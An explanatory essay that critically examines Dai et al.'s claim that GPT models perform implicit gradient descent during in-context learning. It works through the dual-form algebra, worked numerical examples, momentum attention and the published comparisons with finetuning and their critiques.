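# Dai et al.'s claim that GPT's in-context learning is implicit gradient descent

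## What the paper claims, and the ideas it rests on

In-context learning happens when a language model does a task better because its prompt contains solved examples of that task. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. GPT models, which are neural networks that predict the next word of a text from the words before it, can improve considerably this way. One with 1.3 billion weights classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative with 70.5% accuracy when given only the sentence, and with 92.7% accuracy when the prompt also included up to 32 labelled sentences.

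In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) reported those figures and proposed that the model is in effect finetuning itself by gradient descent as it processes the prompt. (The 92.7% is a best case, because they tried seven random seeds for drawing the examples and kept the one that scored highest on the validation data.) If they are right, a well-understood procedure explains in-context learning, which is poorly understood. The claim interests AI safety researchers because, if true, it would also suggest that ordinary training on text can produce a network containing a learning algorithm that nobody wrote.

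### A prompt and its parts

The template for the film-review test is plain. With invented sentences, a prompt with two examples looks like this:

```
Sentence: A warm, funny film with a terrific cast.
Label: Positive
Sentence: Two hours of my life that I want back.
Label: Negative
Sentence: The jokes land and the ending is a delight.
Label:
```

The two labeled sentences are the demonstrations, and the unlabeled sentence is the query. The model produces a vector at the last position, and the experimenters take the inner product of that vector with the model's stored vector for each permitted answer, "Negative" and "Positive". They count the answer with the larger product as the model's answer, rather than having the model write free text. The zero-shot version omits the first four lines, so the model answers the query with no demonstrations and no extra training.

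Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) drew wide attention to in-context learning with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, on more than two dozen datasets, typically with 10 to 100 demonstrations. They chose their terms to leave open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes a pattern from its training. One can therefore use the term "in-context learning" without claiming that the model learns in the full sense, as it would by gradient descent.

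The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists gradient descent as one of several ways researchers have interpreted in-context learning, alongside Bayesian inference, linear regression and meta-learning (roughly, learning how to learn). There is still no agreed explanation, and *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes the theory as unsettled even for the classes of function on which in-context learning reportedly succeeds.

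### Gradient descent and finetuning

A neural network ordinarily learns by changing its weights. A loss function measures how wrong the model's answers are on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly, and gradient descent moves each weight a little the other way, then repeats. For a model $M$ with weights $\Theta_0$ and $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, write one step essentially like this:

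$$\Theta_1 = \Theta_0 - \eta \, \nabla_{\Theta} \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} J\big(M_{\Theta_0}(x_i),\, y_i\big) \right)$$

Here $J$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Finding the gradient in a deep network requires back-propagation, which starts from the error at the output and works backward through the layers to compute a gradient for each layer's weights.

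Finetuning applies the same procedure to a pretrained model, a network that already predicts text. The model is trained further on examples of one task, usually thousands to hundreds of thousands of them, according to Brown and colleagues. The finetuned model then takes only the query as input, and whatever it learned from the examples is stored in its new weights.

During in-context learning, the prompt passes through the network from the first layer to the last. No error signal travels back from the output, and the weights don't change. Calling this gradient descent therefore requires finding something in the forward pass that functions as a gradient, which Dai et al. look for in attention.

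### Attention

GPT models are Transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A Transformer represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer of a GPT model contains a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, and an attention module, which is the only part of the layer that carries information from one token to another. The demonstrations can therefore affect the answer only through attention.

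Inside the module, three trained matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ turn a token's vector into a query vector, a key and a value. (The query vector belongs to a single token and is a different thing from the query at the end of the prompt.) The module takes the inner product of the current token's query vector $q$ with the key $k_i$ of each token so far, and divides by the square root of the vectors' dimension $d$ to keep the scores from growing too large. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one: it raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the sum of the values $v_i$ in those proportions:

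$$\text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{\,k_i \cdot q/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{\,k_j \cdot q/\sqrt{d}}}$$

The module recomputes these attention weights $a_i$ for every prompt, while the three matrices stay fixed after training. A real model runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel in every layer.

A token in a GPT model can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The last "Label:" in the prompt above therefore draws on the keys and values of both demonstrations, while the query has no effect on either demonstration.

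Demonstrations change the output without changing any weight matrix because they add keys and values to the attention sum. Any text placed before the query would do the same, so this doesn't explain why labelled examples push the answer toward the right label.

### What Dai and colleagues propose

In Dai et al.'s account, the pretrained GPT model acts as a "meta-optimizer". During the forward pass, it produces "meta-gradients" from the demonstrations and applies them to the original model through attention. This adapts the model to the task, much as finetuning would.

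In matrix terms, the meta-gradients are the attention values of the demonstration tokens, one vector per token. Applying them means adding them, weighted by how well their keys match the query, to the output the query would have received without the demonstrations. The adapted model is the original network with its weights unchanged, but its attention behaves as though someone had added an update to a matrix inside it. This calculation does not differentiate a loss. The paper uses the word "gradient" by analogy with a linear layer under gradient descent, whose formula, in what the paper calls its dual form, has error signals where attention has values.

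Dai and colleagues use their own term, "meta-optimizer", for the role they give GPT. It differs by one letter from "mesa-optimizer", an established term in AI safety. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is an optimizer in this sense.

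The same authors had already used "meta-optimizer" for something else, a system whose task is to produce or tune another optimizer. It is one level above the training process, whereas a mesa-optimizer is one level below. Dai and colleagues do not discuss that distinction or use the word "mesa-optimizer" in their argument.

Damai Dai and Zhifang Sui were at Peking University, Yutao Sun at Tsinghua University, and Li Dong, Yaru Hao, Shuming Ma and Furu Wei at Microsoft Research, where Dai and Sun did the work as interns. They posted the paper on arXiv, a preprint server, in December 2022 with the subtitle "Language Models Secretly Perform Gradient Descent as Meta-Optimizers". In their May 2023 revision, they replaced "Secretly" with "Implicitly" but kept "Perform". They also presented the work as a poster at a workshop of ICLR 2023, a machine learning conference, and published it that July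 in the Findings of ACL 2023, a volume of the main computational linguistics conference. Both titles are still in circulation because the ACL conference's online record has "Secretly" while the published text has "Implicitly".

Dai et al. list four contributions. The first is the dual form, along with the interpretation of in-context learning as meta-optimization. The second is the further interpretation of in-context learning as implicit finetuning. The third is a set of supporting measurements on real tasks. The fourth is a modified attention that uses momentum, a standard refinement of gradient descent, and that outperformed ordinary attention in their tests.

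Dai and colleagues saw the setting as the main novelty of their work. Other groups were asking in the same months whether in-context learning is some known algorithm, but they studied models they had trained for the purpose. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a Transformer with 9.5 million weights from scratch on input-output pairs from random linear functions, with no text. Given examples of a new function, the model predicted about as well as least squares, the optimal method for that problem. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that a Transformer's weights can be chosen so that it carries out a step of gradient descent on linear regression, though the model they trained for their main comparison was closer to exact least squares than to a single gradient step. In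 December, the same month as Dai and colleagues' preprint, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, went as far as calling their trained regression models mesa-optimizers.

Dai and colleagues instead tested two existing GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six classification datasets: four of sentences labelled for sentiment or subjectivity, one of news topics, and one in which the model judges whether a statement follows from a passage. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), who criticise the paper in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, still single it out for using full-sized Transformers, realistic tasks and models trained only to predict text.

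This setting also makes the claim harder to establish, because showing that some weights would let a Transformer imitate gradient descent does not show that pretraining on text produces such weights. Shen and colleagues stress this difference, and they read Dai and colleagues as claiming an equivalence for any pretrained Transformer and any well-defined task. Dai and colleagues' title suggests this broad reading, but their limitations section states that they tested only classification and models with at most 2.7 billion weights.

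### Three claims under one title

"Perform gradient descent" can mean at least three things here.

The most modest claim is that the demonstrations' contribution to attention can be written as a matrix added to another matrix, as if an update had changed the model. Algebra alone is enough to check this. If the rewriting works, it works whatever numbers the trained matrices contain, so it cannot by itself distinguish a model that learns well from its prompt from one that learns nothing.

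A claim about resemblance asks for more. Give a model some demonstrations and a query. Then finetune a copy of the model on those same demonstrations and give the copy the query alone. If in-context learning is implicit finetuning, the two should agree:

$$M_{\Theta_0}(\text{demonstrations},\, x) \approx M_{\Theta_1}(x)$$

Deutch and colleagues call the hypothesis that in-context learning mimics finetuning of the model itself the "strong" correspondence. If it holds, a model shown examples in its prompt and the same model finetuned on them should agree in their answers, and perhaps in their internal activity too. How closely they agree is an empirical question, and most of Dai and colleagues' experiments are relevant to it.

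A further claim, about mechanism, is that during the forward pass the model has an objective and adjusts some quantities step by step to do better on it. Anyone who makes this claim needs to answer the questions raised in the post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*: which models GPT would be training and on which loss functions, how its activations would represent them, and how it would get a loss from a natural-language prompt. GPT could be a mesa-optimizer only if a claim of this kind were true, because Hubinger and colleagues define the term by what a system computes internally and exclude systems that merely behave as if they were optimizing. Their example of an excluded system is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without running an optimization algorithm.

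Even a close match between in-context learning and finetuning would not establish the mechanism, because two procedures can reach similar answers in different ways. A model might also run gradient descent on something small, such as a linear rule held in its activations, and look nothing like a finetuned copy of itself. Deutch and colleagues trace some of the field's confusion to a difference in what gradient descent adjusts. In the regression studies it usually adjusts a small function inside the network, whereas in Dai and colleagues' paper it adjusts the network's own weights.

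Dai and colleagues shift from one reading of their claim to another without saying so. In the abstract they write that in-context learning "behaves similarly to explicit finetuning", which is a claim about resemblance. Later, under the heading "Both Perform Gradient Descent", they argue that in-context learning and finetuning each add an update to the same matrix.

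## The derivation: attention written as a weight update

Dai and colleagues take an identity about how training changes a linear layer and apply it in reverse. Mark Aizerman, Emmanuil Braverman and Lev Rozonoer published the identity in 1964 for the perceptron, an early one-layer network. In *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) restated it in terms of keys, values and attention, and acknowledged that none of the mathematics was new.

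### The dual form

A linear layer multiplies its input vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. During training it receives an input $x_i$ and produces $Wx_i$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is an outer product (a column vector times a row vector): the gradient at the layer's output, times $x_i^\top$. A gradient step therefore adds $e_i x_i^\top$ to $W$, where the error signal $e_i$ is the output gradient multiplied by the negative learning rate. After $N$ examples, starting from weights $W_0$, the layer treats a new input $x$ like this:

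$$Wx = \Big(W_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i x_i^\top\Big)x = W_0x + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i\,(x_i^\top x)$$

The last sum is linear attention. Its keys are the training inputs, its values are the error signals, and its query is the new input.

Irie and colleagues used the identity in this direction to see which training examples a small image classifier or language model draws on for a new input. Every value in their sum was an actual error signal, because it came from a loss.

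The identity $\left(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\right) q = \sum_i v_i (k_i^\top q)$ holds for any vectors $k_i$ and $v_i$, whether or not they came from training. Irie and colleagues also point out that a layer's attention form is not unique, since many different sets of keys and values produce the same weight matrix. We know what the values are when we start from a loss, but when we start from an attention sum we know only that they are vectors.

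### Running it backwards

Dai and colleagues start from the attention sum. Let $X'$ hold the vectors that enter the attention module for the demonstration tokens, $X$ the vectors for the query's own tokens, and $q$ the query vector of the current token. A standard attention head computes

$$W_V[X';X]\;\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(W_K[X';X])^\top q}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

They then remove the softmax and the scaling factor $\sqrt d$, "for ease of qualitative analysis". What remains is linear attention, which splits into one sum over the query's tokens and one over the demonstrations:

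$$\underbrace{W_VX(W_KX)^\top}_{W_{\text{ZSL}}}q \;+\; \underbrace{W_VX'(W_KX')^\top}_{\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}}q \;=\; (W_{\text{ZSL}}+\Delta W_{\text{ICL}})\,q$$

ZSL stands for zero-shot learning and ICL for in-context learning. The matrix $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$ is a sum with one term per demonstration token, the outer product of that token's value and key. The values, which Dai and colleagues call meta-gradients, take the place of the error signals in the dual form.

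$W_{\text{ZSL}}$ is computed from the values and keys of the query's own tokens, so it changes with every query and, despite its name, is not a weight matrix stored in the model. From the second layer on, the representations of those tokens already contain information from the demonstrations, so the matrix is no longer the one a zero-shot run would produce.

Finetuning also looks different from in-context learning when one writes it out. Dai and colleagues compare in-context learning with finetuning that changes only $W_K$ and $W_V$, which turns the head's linear form into $(W_V+\Delta W_V)XX^\top(W_K+\Delta W_K)^\top q$. They collect everything new in this expression into a matrix $\Delta W_{\text{FT}}$ and observe that it, too, is an addition to $W_{\text{ZSL}}$. Multiplying out the brackets gives

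$$\Delta W_{\text{FT}} = \Delta W_V XX^\top W_K^\top + W_V XX^\top \Delta W_K^\top + \Delta W_V XX^\top \Delta W_K^\top$$

Every term of the fine-tuning update contains the query's tokens $X$, whereas the only tokens in $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$ are those of the demonstrations. The two updates occupy the same place in the formula, but nothing in the algebra suggests that they are similar.

Dropping the softmax also removes the competition for attention between the demonstrations and the query's tokens. Softmax weights sum to one, so attention to the demonstrations reduces attention to the query's tokens. If the demonstrations receive a share $\lambda$ of the attention, the true output is $(1-\lambda)$ times what the query's tokens alone would give, plus $\lambda$ times what the demonstrations alone would give. The demonstrations therefore shrink the zero-shot part as well as adding to it, and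 $\lambda$ varies with $q$, so no fixed matrix added to an unchanged $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ reproduces the result. Dai and colleagues list the approximation among their limitations.

Later theory avoids this limitation, but with caveats. *Brewing Knowledge in Context* (2025) restates a version of the dual form for softmax attention. In this version, the gradient step happens in a higher-dimensional space where the softmax's exponentials become inner products. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) gives conditions under which softmax attention behaves like linear attention when the prompt is very long, and applies them to a model that learns linear regression in context.

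### A worked example

Suppose two demonstration tokens have the keys $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and the values $2$ and $-1$, which are single numbers for simplicity. The query is $(3,1)$. Its inner products with the keys are 3 and 1, so linear attention gives $2\times3 + (-1)\times1 = 5$. The same keys and values give the weight update $\Delta W = 2\,(1,0) - 1\,(0,1) = (2,-1)$, and multiplying $\Delta W$ by the query also gives 5.

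Now train a real linear layer on the same numbers. The inputs are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the targets are $2$ and $-1$, the loss is half the squared error summed over both examples, the learning rate is 1, and the starting weights are $(1,1)$. The layer at first predicts 1 for both examples. Its error signals, target minus prediction, are therefore $1$ and $-2$. One gradient step gives $\Delta W = (1,-2)$, which contributes $3-2 = 1$ for the input $(3,1)$, where attention contributed 5. (The trained layer's total output does happen to be 5, because its starting weights already supplied 4. Adding the attention update to those starting weights would give 9.)

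The two agree when the starting weights are zero, because the layer then predicts 0 for everything and its error signals are the targets. In general, though, a value is an error signal for this loss only if it equals the target minus the current prediction, multiplied by the learning rate. The identity doesn't require this, so even a head whose values record the positions of commas has a $\Delta W$.

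### Weights that do carry out a gradient step

The regression study by von Oswald and colleagues supplies what the identity lacks. In their set-up each token is a pair $(x_i, y_i)$, an input joined to its target. They choose key and query matrices that copy out $x_i$, and a value matrix that computes $W_0x_i - y_i$, the prediction of a starting model $W_0$ minus the target. A last matrix multiplies the result by $\eta/N$, the learning rate divided by the number of examples. For a test input $x_{\text{test}}$, linear attention then adds

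$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0x_i-y_i)\,x_i^\top x_{\text{test}} = -\Delta W\,x_{\text{test}}$$

to the slot where the answer belongs, and $\Delta W$ is exactly one gradient step on the loss $\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i\|Wx_i-y_i\|^2$. The sign is the wrong way round, so they start the slot at $-W_0x_{\text{test}}$ and flip the sign when they read out the answer.

With $\eta = 2$ in the worked example, $\eta/N = 1$ and the values become $-1$ and $2$. The slot starts at $-4$, and attention adds $-3+2=-1$, which brings it to $-5$. Flipping the sign gives $5$, the same as the trained layer's total output. The word "gradient" is literal here because the values are regression errors.

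Training can produce weights like these. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer on a stream of random regression problems, each typically with ten examples of ten-dimensional inputs. They compared it with one gradient step from zero weights, using the best learning rate they could find. On 10,000 new problems, the layer and the gradient step made almost the same predictions. Both also got worse in similar ways on inputs larger than any in training. After a simple rescaling, the trained matrices matched the hand-built ones, and a layer with the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss as either. The match in weights is much better evidence about mechanism than a match in outputs alone, because it identifies the computation in the weights.

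The evidence is also narrow. Models with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. When von Oswald and colleagues restored the softmax and layer normalization, the match was weaker but still good. They expected their findings to explain only part of how Transformers learn in context.

Later papers analyze softmax attention. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) finds that softmax attention with several heads, trained on regression, learns to predict as gradient descent would, because the heads together approximate linear attention. A single softmax head instead learns kernel regression, which predicts a weighted average of the example targets. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) derives a gradient step from a single softmax head, but with hand-picked matrices and starting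 weights of zero. Even then, the output matches the step in direction only as the prompt length approaches infinity. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) repeats the linear-attention construction as a baseline and warns that practical Transformers violate its assumptions.

As in the worked example, starting weights matter in *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent* (Xie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which studies regression problems whose true weights have a nonzero average. On these problems, linear attention does worse than one gradient step, and adding heads does not close the gap. According to Xie and colleagues, the layer needs an initial guess at the query's answer. If the guess is what the average weights would predict, a single head reproduces the gradient step, and any other guess leaves a constant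 error. They also put initial guesses into the prompts of the pretrained models LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the models' ratings of sentence similarity became more accurate. That fits their account, though a good hint would help under almost any theory of in-context learning.

### Do real models have such weights?

Shen and colleagues argue that the hand-built matrices are very unlike those of a real language model because they are mostly zeros. In LLaMA, a pretrained model whose token vectors have 4,096 entries, the construction would need key and query matrices with more than 99.99% zeros and a value matrix with about 75%. They counted the near-zero weights in LLaMA and found far fewer than the construction requires.

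They also object that the construction divides by the number of examples, which changes from prompt to prompt, and that it breaks down when there are none. When they followed GPT-J, another pretrained model, through part of its training, its in-context ability on news topics barely changed while its weights kept changing. That would be surprising if the ability depended on one special setting of the weights.

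The sparsity count is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on the coordinates in which a model stores its vectors. Rotating the coordinates turns a matrix full of zeros into a dense one that does the same job. Von Oswald and colleagues note that only certain products of their matrices have to match the construction. The division is easier to explain in a model with softmax, whose weights sum to one however many tokens there are. Still, the regression studies don't look for the mechanism in a pretrained model in any coordinates.

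### An exact version, with softmax

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, avoid the linear approximation altogether. They look one step further along, at the feed-forward network that receives the attention module's output. Let $A(x)$ be that output for a token $x$ with no context, $A(C,x)$ the output when context $C$ precedes it, and $W$ the first weight matrix of the feed-forward network. They look for a change $\Delta W$ that has the same effect as the context, so that $(W+\Delta W)A(x) = W A(C,x)$. The smallest one is

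$$\Delta W = \frac{W\big(A(C,x)-A(x)\big)\,A(x)^\top}{\|A(x)\|^2}$$

This is a rank-1 matrix, a single column times a single row. The result is exact for any kind of attention, provided $A(x)$ is not zero. Real Transformers also have skip connections, which carry the attention output around the feed-forward network. Dherin and colleagues account for these by also changing a bias vector. They trained a ten-layer Transformer on regression and found that the outputs of the prompted model and the patched model without a prompt matched to about one part in a million.

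For example, let $W=(1,1)$ and $A(x)=(1,0)$, and suppose the context changes the attention output to $(1,2)$. The layer's output then rises from 1 to 3. The formula gives $\Delta W=(2,0)$, and the patched weights $(3,1)$ also map $(1,0)$ to 3. But if a second token's attention output without the context is $(0,1)$, the old and patched weights both give 1, so the patch leaves that token's output unchanged even if the context would have changed it.

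The patch therefore differs from token to token, whereas finetuning produces the same weights for every query. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge this and fit a single fixed patch that approximates the separate ones. They also cite a 2024 proof by Chen and colleagues that the existing attention weights of a standard linear-attention Transformer cannot, in general, absorb a context exactly.

Is any of this gradient descent? Dherin and colleagues show that if the context arrives one token at a time, the implied weights form a sequence, and each step in it is a gradient step on some loss. In the revised version of the paper, their Remark 2.7 explains why this is so easy to arrange. Take any sequence of matrices at all, $W_{i+1}=W_i+G_i$, choose a learning rate $h$, and define the loss

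$$L_i(W) = -\frac{1}{h}\,\text{trace}(G_i^\top W)$$

The gradient of this loss is $-G_i/h$, so one gradient step adds exactly $G_i$. Even a sequence of random changes is gradient descent in this sense. The loss is linear, so it has no minimum, and one must know the update to write the loss down. The same construction turns the values $2$ and $-1$ of the worked example into error signals, but for a loss without targets.

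Dherin and colleagues point out that each of their updates measures how much one more token changes the attention output, and that for linear attention with suitable weights the updates add up to a gradient step on a real least-squares loss. They also finetuned the feed-forward weights of a regression-trained Transformer on the same examples, and found that the finetuning updates and the implied ones pointed in similar directions and lowered the loss in similar ways. This comparison is informative because the two sets of updates could have differed.

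The theorem holds even for prompts with no demonstrations and for untrained networks with random weights. It also holds for recurrent networks, an older design, though in their test the implied updates of these networks did not settle down as the prompt grew. Deutch and colleagues found a related problem in experiments, where untrained models scored about as high as trained ones on similarity to finetuning.

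Some loss always fits, so an equivalence is only as informative as its conditions. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) state theirs explicitly in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*. They consider prompts that list a model's earlier outputs with a score for each, and choose weights that make linear attention add up the outputs in proportion to their scores. They compare this sum with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes high-reward outputs more likely. In a simplified one-layer linear model, the two are equal if the scores average zero and the output matrix is the identity. Without those conditions, they call the relation a structural analogy. Von Oswald and colleagues matched the same linear attention to regression, so which algorithm it matches depends on the matrices and on what the tokens contain.

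### Momentum attention

Dai and colleagues also used their analogy to design something. Gradient descent with momentum moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients, with older gradients counting for less. If attention values are meta-gradients, they reasoned, attention might benefit from the same treatment. Their modified attention adds a decaying sum of earlier values to the ordinary output for token $t$:

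$$\text{MoAttn}(V,K,q_t) = \text{Attn}(V,K,q_t) + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\eta^{\,t-i}\,v_i$$

In this formula $\eta$ is a decay factor between 0 and 1, not a learning rate.

Dai et al. trained two GPT models with 350 million weights from scratch, one with ordinary attention and one with modified attention. On validation texts of 1,024 tokens, the modified model had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 15.02, compared with 15.14 for the ordinary one, and the difference was similar on shorter texts. With up to 32 demonstrations in the prompt, the modification raised average accuracy on six datasets from 51.9% to 54.7%. The gains ranged from 0.3 points on questions about everyday physics to 6.3 on IMDB film reviews.

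Dai and colleagues count these gains as support for their theory, but the added term follows the analogy only loosely. In the dual form, the update from each token is the outer product $v_i k_i^\top$. Applying momentum to these updates would keep the keys, so each earlier value would still be weighted by how well its key matches the query. The added term has no keys and weights each value only by how recent it is.

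A simpler explanation of the gain, which Dai and colleagues mention themselves, is that the extra term strengthens attention's recency bias, its preference for nearby tokens. They cite earlier work in which such a bias helped language models. They trained only one model of each design and did not include a third with a different kind of recency bias, so the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

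## Comparisons of in-context learning with finetuning in pretrained models

Dai and colleagues tested the claimed resemblance between in-context learning and finetuning on their two GPT models, which were released with the fairseq toolkit.

### The design

For each of six datasets, Dai et al. placed up to 32 demonstrations in the prompt, then finetuned a copy of the model on the same demonstrations. To make finetuning as similar to in-context learning as they could, they updated only $W_K$ and $W_V$, as in their algebra, and took a single gradient step on each demonstration, in the order of the prompt. They chose the learning rate for each dataset by validation accuracy, usually from 36 candidates. On SST5, none of the 36 raised the smaller model's accuracy above its zero-shot level, so they searched more finely until they found one that did, by 0.2 points.

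These are the smaller model's results, in per cent. The last column is a measure of agreement, explained below.

| Dataset | Zero-shot accuracy | Finetuned accuracy | In-context accuracy | Recall of finetuning's corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews, two labels) | 70.5 | 73.9 | 92.7 | 91.84 |
| SST5 (film reviews, five labels) | 39.3 | 39.5 | 45.0 | 66.67 |
| MR (film reviews, two labels) | 65.9 | 73.0 | 89.0 | 97.08 |
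| Subj (subjective or objective) | 72.6 | 77.8 | 90.0 | 87.17 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 46.3 | 65.3 | 79.2 | 83.08 |
| CB (does a statement follow?) | 37.5 | 55.4 | 57.1 | 87.50 |

Before reporting any measurements, Dai and colleagues list four properties that in-context learning shares with this kind of finetuning: both perform gradient descent, learn from the same examples, take them in the same order, and act on attention's keys and values. An early critic objected that most of these properties describe the experimental set-up. Dai and colleagues supplied the same examples in the same order and finetuned only the key and value matrices. The remaining property, that both perform gradient descent, is the paper's thesis.

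The restrictions are still reasonable as experimental design because they give the two procedures the best chance of matching. A weak match under these conditions is therefore evidence against the theory.

### Four measures of similarity

The first measure, the recall score, compares answers. Among the queries that the zero-shot model gets wrong and the finetuned model gets right, it is the share that in-context learning also gets right. The score averaged 85.56% for the smaller model and 89.39% for the larger one. Dai and colleagues conclude that in-context learning covers most of what finetuning gets right.

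Dai et al. give no chance level for recall, the share of finetuning's corrections that in-context learning also makes, and that level could be high. On SST2, the smaller model's recall was 91.84%, but in-context learning got 92.7% of all queries right. A method that accurate would repeat most of finetuning's corrections however it worked. In-context learning got 7.3% of the queries wrong, and the zero-shot model got 29.5% wrong. Even if all of in-context learning's errors were on queries that the zero-shot model also missed, in-context learning would still have got about 75% of those queries right.

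Recall also leaves out the queries that in-context learning got right and finetuning got wrong. On SST2, finetuning missed 26.1% of the queries and in-context learning missed only 7.3%, so in-context learning must have correctly answered at least 72% of the queries that finetuning missed.

The results support the theory better on tasks where in-context learning is less accurate. On CB, recall was 87.5% compared with an accuracy of 57.1%, and on SST5 it was 66.67% compared with 45.0%, so the two methods seem to correct many of the same queries. But this might only be because the zero-shot model overuses one label, in which case anything that gets it to use the others will fix the same queries. CB also has only 56 validation examples, which makes its scores unstable.

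Dai and colleagues also compared how in-context learning and finetuning change the output of each attention layer. They recorded that output at the last token in the zero-shot, in-context and finetuned conditions. They then subtracted the zero-shot output from each of the other two and took the cosine of the two differences, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine averaged 0.186 for the smaller model and 0.225 for the larger one. Random changes scored within 0.002 of zero, as expected, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular. The similarity is therefore real but slight, since a cosine of 0.186 is an angle of about 79 degrees.

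Random noise is also an easy baseline to beat. A random change to a model usually makes it worse, whereas finetuning and in-context learning both make it better. As the same critic pointed out, any two helpful changes may resemble each other more than they resemble noise, whatever mechanism produced them. Dai and colleagues did not include a more demanding control, such as a helpful change from a third source like a prompt that describes the task in words.

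They also compared the last token's attention scores over the query tokens, taken before the softmax and excluding the demonstrations. For the smaller model, the in-context scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.338 with the zero-shot scores and 0.442 with the finetuned model's scores. For the larger model, the averages were 0.355 and 0.434. AGNews alone accounted for more than half of each difference. For the larger model, the similarity with the finetuned scores was the same as with the zero-shot scores on SST2 and slightly lower on CB.

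The last measure is how similarly the two procedures rank the training tokens. A finetuned model has no demonstrations in its prompt to attend to, so in place of attention weights Dai and colleagues used the inner product of each training token's query vector with that of the last token in the new query. They compared this ranking with the in-context attention weights using Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of token pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.193 and 0.214, against zero for random weights. The rankings therefore agreed on about 60% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

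### Deutch and colleagues' re-analysis

Deutch and colleagues reran the two cosine comparisons on the 1.3-billion-weight model, averaging over three random seeds, and found problems with both the measures and the baselines.

One problem is that Dai and colleagues scaled each attention output to length 1 before subtracting. This can create similarity where there is none. Let $z$ be the zero-shot output, and let in-context learning and finetuning add unrelated random vectors $r$ and $r'$, each with squared length $3\|z\|^2$. In many dimensions $r$, $r'$ and $z$ are almost perpendicular to one another, so $z+r$ and $z+r'$ both have length $2\|z\|$. After scaling, the in-context change is

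$$\frac{z+r}{2\|z\|} - \frac{z}{\|z\|} = \frac{r-z}{2\|z\|}$$

and the finetuning change is the same with $r'$ in place of $r$. Both now contain a piece of $-z$. The cosine between them is

$$\frac{(r-z)\cdot(r'-z)}{\|r-z\|\,\|r'-z\|} = \frac{\|z\|^2}{2\|z\|\cdot 2\|z\|} = \frac14$$

Two changes with nothing in common therefore score 0.25, more than either of Dai and colleagues' averages. The score is lower for smaller changes, falling to about 0.15 if $r$ and $r'$ are only as long as $z$ and close to zero if they are very small. When Deutch and colleagues repeated the measurement without the scaling, the average fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

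The attention-score measure is flawed in a different way, because it compares raw scores rather than the changes in them. Anything all three conditions share can therefore dominate the result. When Deutch and colleagues subtracted the zero-shot scores first, the average cosine similarity fell from 0.435 to 0.267.

They also ran the comparisons on models that had never learned anything. One had entirely random weights. Another kept the trained embeddings (the stored vectors for tokens and positions) and the layer-normalization weights, with everything else random. Such models have no in-context learning ability, so any similarity they show between prompting and finetuning can't come from a learning algorithm acquired in training. These are the results for the five datasets they reported:

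| Measure | Model | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in attention output | Trained | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| | Only embeddings trained | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| | Untrained | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Change in attention scores | Trained | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| | Only embeddings trained | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
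| | Untrained | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

The untrained model matched or beat the trained one on attention outputs for every dataset except CB. On attention scores, the trained model was well ahead on SST5, ahead on SST2 and Subj, and narrowly behind on MR and CB.

Deutch and colleagues call the baseline result strong evidence against the strong correspondence. I think it is safer to conclude only that a similarity score neither supports the correspondence nor rules it out if random weights can match it. The attention-score results leave open the possibility that some similarity does come from training.

 

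### Layer causality

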